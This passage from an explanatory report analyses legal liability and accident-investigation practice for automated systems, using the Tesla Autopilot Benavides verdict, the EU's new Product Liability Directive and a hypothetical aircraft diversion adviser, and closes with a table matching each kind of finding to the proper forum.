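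The 67% and 33% are legal shares of fault, which have to add up to 100%. They are not causal scores, so a safety report should not copy them. If the jury was right that better safeguards would have prevented the crash, then both the missing safeguards and the driver's inattention were necessary for it, and each would have a degree of responsibility of 1.

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked safeguards because it did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, use a camera to check that the driver was watching, or brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, counters that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which the Chamber and its co-signatories say overrode the car's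 safety features. They warn that such verdicts will make companies afraid to introduce new safety technology.

This argument is partly persuasive, because braking for hazards outside the lane could cause more false alarms, and a sudden stop can lead to another collision. But the first two safeguards concern how people use Autopilot. A company that introduces a system that drivers may rely on too much can reasonably be expected to consider where they will use it and whether they will keep watching the road.

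Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported. It had also denied having certain crash data, which an outside researcher later recovered. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for violations she called "willful" and "deliberate", Electrek reported. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and in July Florida's attorney general, supported by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

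Most lawsuits over such accidents never reach a verdict. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) describes a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver, who had engaged Autopilot about 12 minutes earlier. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading, but Tesla settled on confidential terms before a jury could decide. Other drivers learn little from a confidential settlement, so the safety investigation has to be independent of the lawsuit.

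### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but does not have to show that anyone was careless.

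Passengers hurt in the landing at A could therefore claim against the aircraft's manufacturer and, if the adviser was a defective component, against its developer. Several parts of the directive would help them:

- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.
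- A company generally can't escape liability because the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
- A third party's contribution does not reduce what the company owes the injured person.

The last rule would matter most in a shared decision. If it had applied in the Benavides case, the plaintiffs could have claimed the whole $129 million in compensation from Tesla, which might then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. Under the same rule, the developer of a diversion adviser could not reduce a passenger's compensation by pointing to the captain's mistake. But if the captain claimed for their own injuries, a court could reduce the award for the captain's fault.

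The directive would help passengers less after the overrun at B, because the adviser recommended a different airport. They would have to argue that a defect, perhaps a display that hid the adviser's data sources, led the captain to reject the recommendation. Companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Some of the responsibility gap could therefore remain in law.

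Passengers would probably claim against the airline first. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline must compensate injured passengers without proof of fault up to a limit of roughly $200,000 each. It can avoid liability above that limit by proving that it was not negligent or that a third party alone was at fault. The captain would rarely pay personally. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposal on AI liability that would have made some fault-based claims easier, so national law still governs most claims that an airline or pilot was careless.

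### Keeping safety findings out of court

The limits on releasing witness statements and cockpit voice recordings are one protection. US law adds another by forbidding lawyers to use any part of the NTSB's final accident report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence in a damages case.

The protection has several gaps. In the United States, lawyers may use the factual reports that NTSB staff write. In England, the Court of Appeal ruled in *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014) that a family could use an air accident report as evidence in a claim against a pilot. In every country, a prosecutor can read the published report and learn whom to interview.

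The weighing of benefits against harm creates another leak. After a vintage jet crashed during an airshow at Shoreham in 2015, killing 11 people, police asked the English High Court for material that the safety investigators held. The court released film from cameras in the cockpit but refused to release the pilot's statements to the investigators. It mattered that the cameras were there voluntarily, for private and commercial purposes. A court might see an adviser's log in the same way, even if it contained the crew's questions and doubts. (A jury later acquitted the pilot.)

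Total secrecy would be unfair to injured people, who need evidence to support a claim. The best division gives courts the facts and protects what people say in confidence. Courts should get the AI's inputs, outputs and version directly from the company that holds them, and appoint their own experts to interpret them. Investigators should keep interviews, draft opinions and panel ratings of the captain's choice confidential. EU countries must already have advance arrangements between safety investigators and judicial authorities, and these could specify how to handle AI logs and who may run a replay.

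### Where each finding should go

The table applies these proposals to possible findings about the diversion event. The safety report would contain the facts in the first column but no judgment about whether anyone was at fault.

| Finding | Responsible party | Proper forum |
|---|---|---|
| A different recommendation or crew response would have prevented the accident | None, because this is only a causal finding | Safety report |
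| The captain acted as the airline had taught | The airline, if the training was inadequate | Safety recommendation and the regulator's oversight of the airline |
| The captain forgot a check despite having time for it | The captain, with the airline responsible for retraining | The airline's just culture process |
| The captain knowingly disregarded an unmistakable danger | The captain | The employer, and a criminal court if prosecutors have their own evidence |
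| The adviser lacked radar data and gave no alert | The developer | Safety recommendation, the regulator and a civil court for compensation |
| The developer knew of the flaw and hid it | The developer and the managers involved | The regulator, and civil and criminal courts |
| The regulator never tested whether crews could catch the error | The regulator | Safety recommendation and review by a body independent of the regulator |
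| Nobody could reasonably have found the flaw beforehand | No party at fault | Safety report, and a civil court where the law allows compensation without fault |
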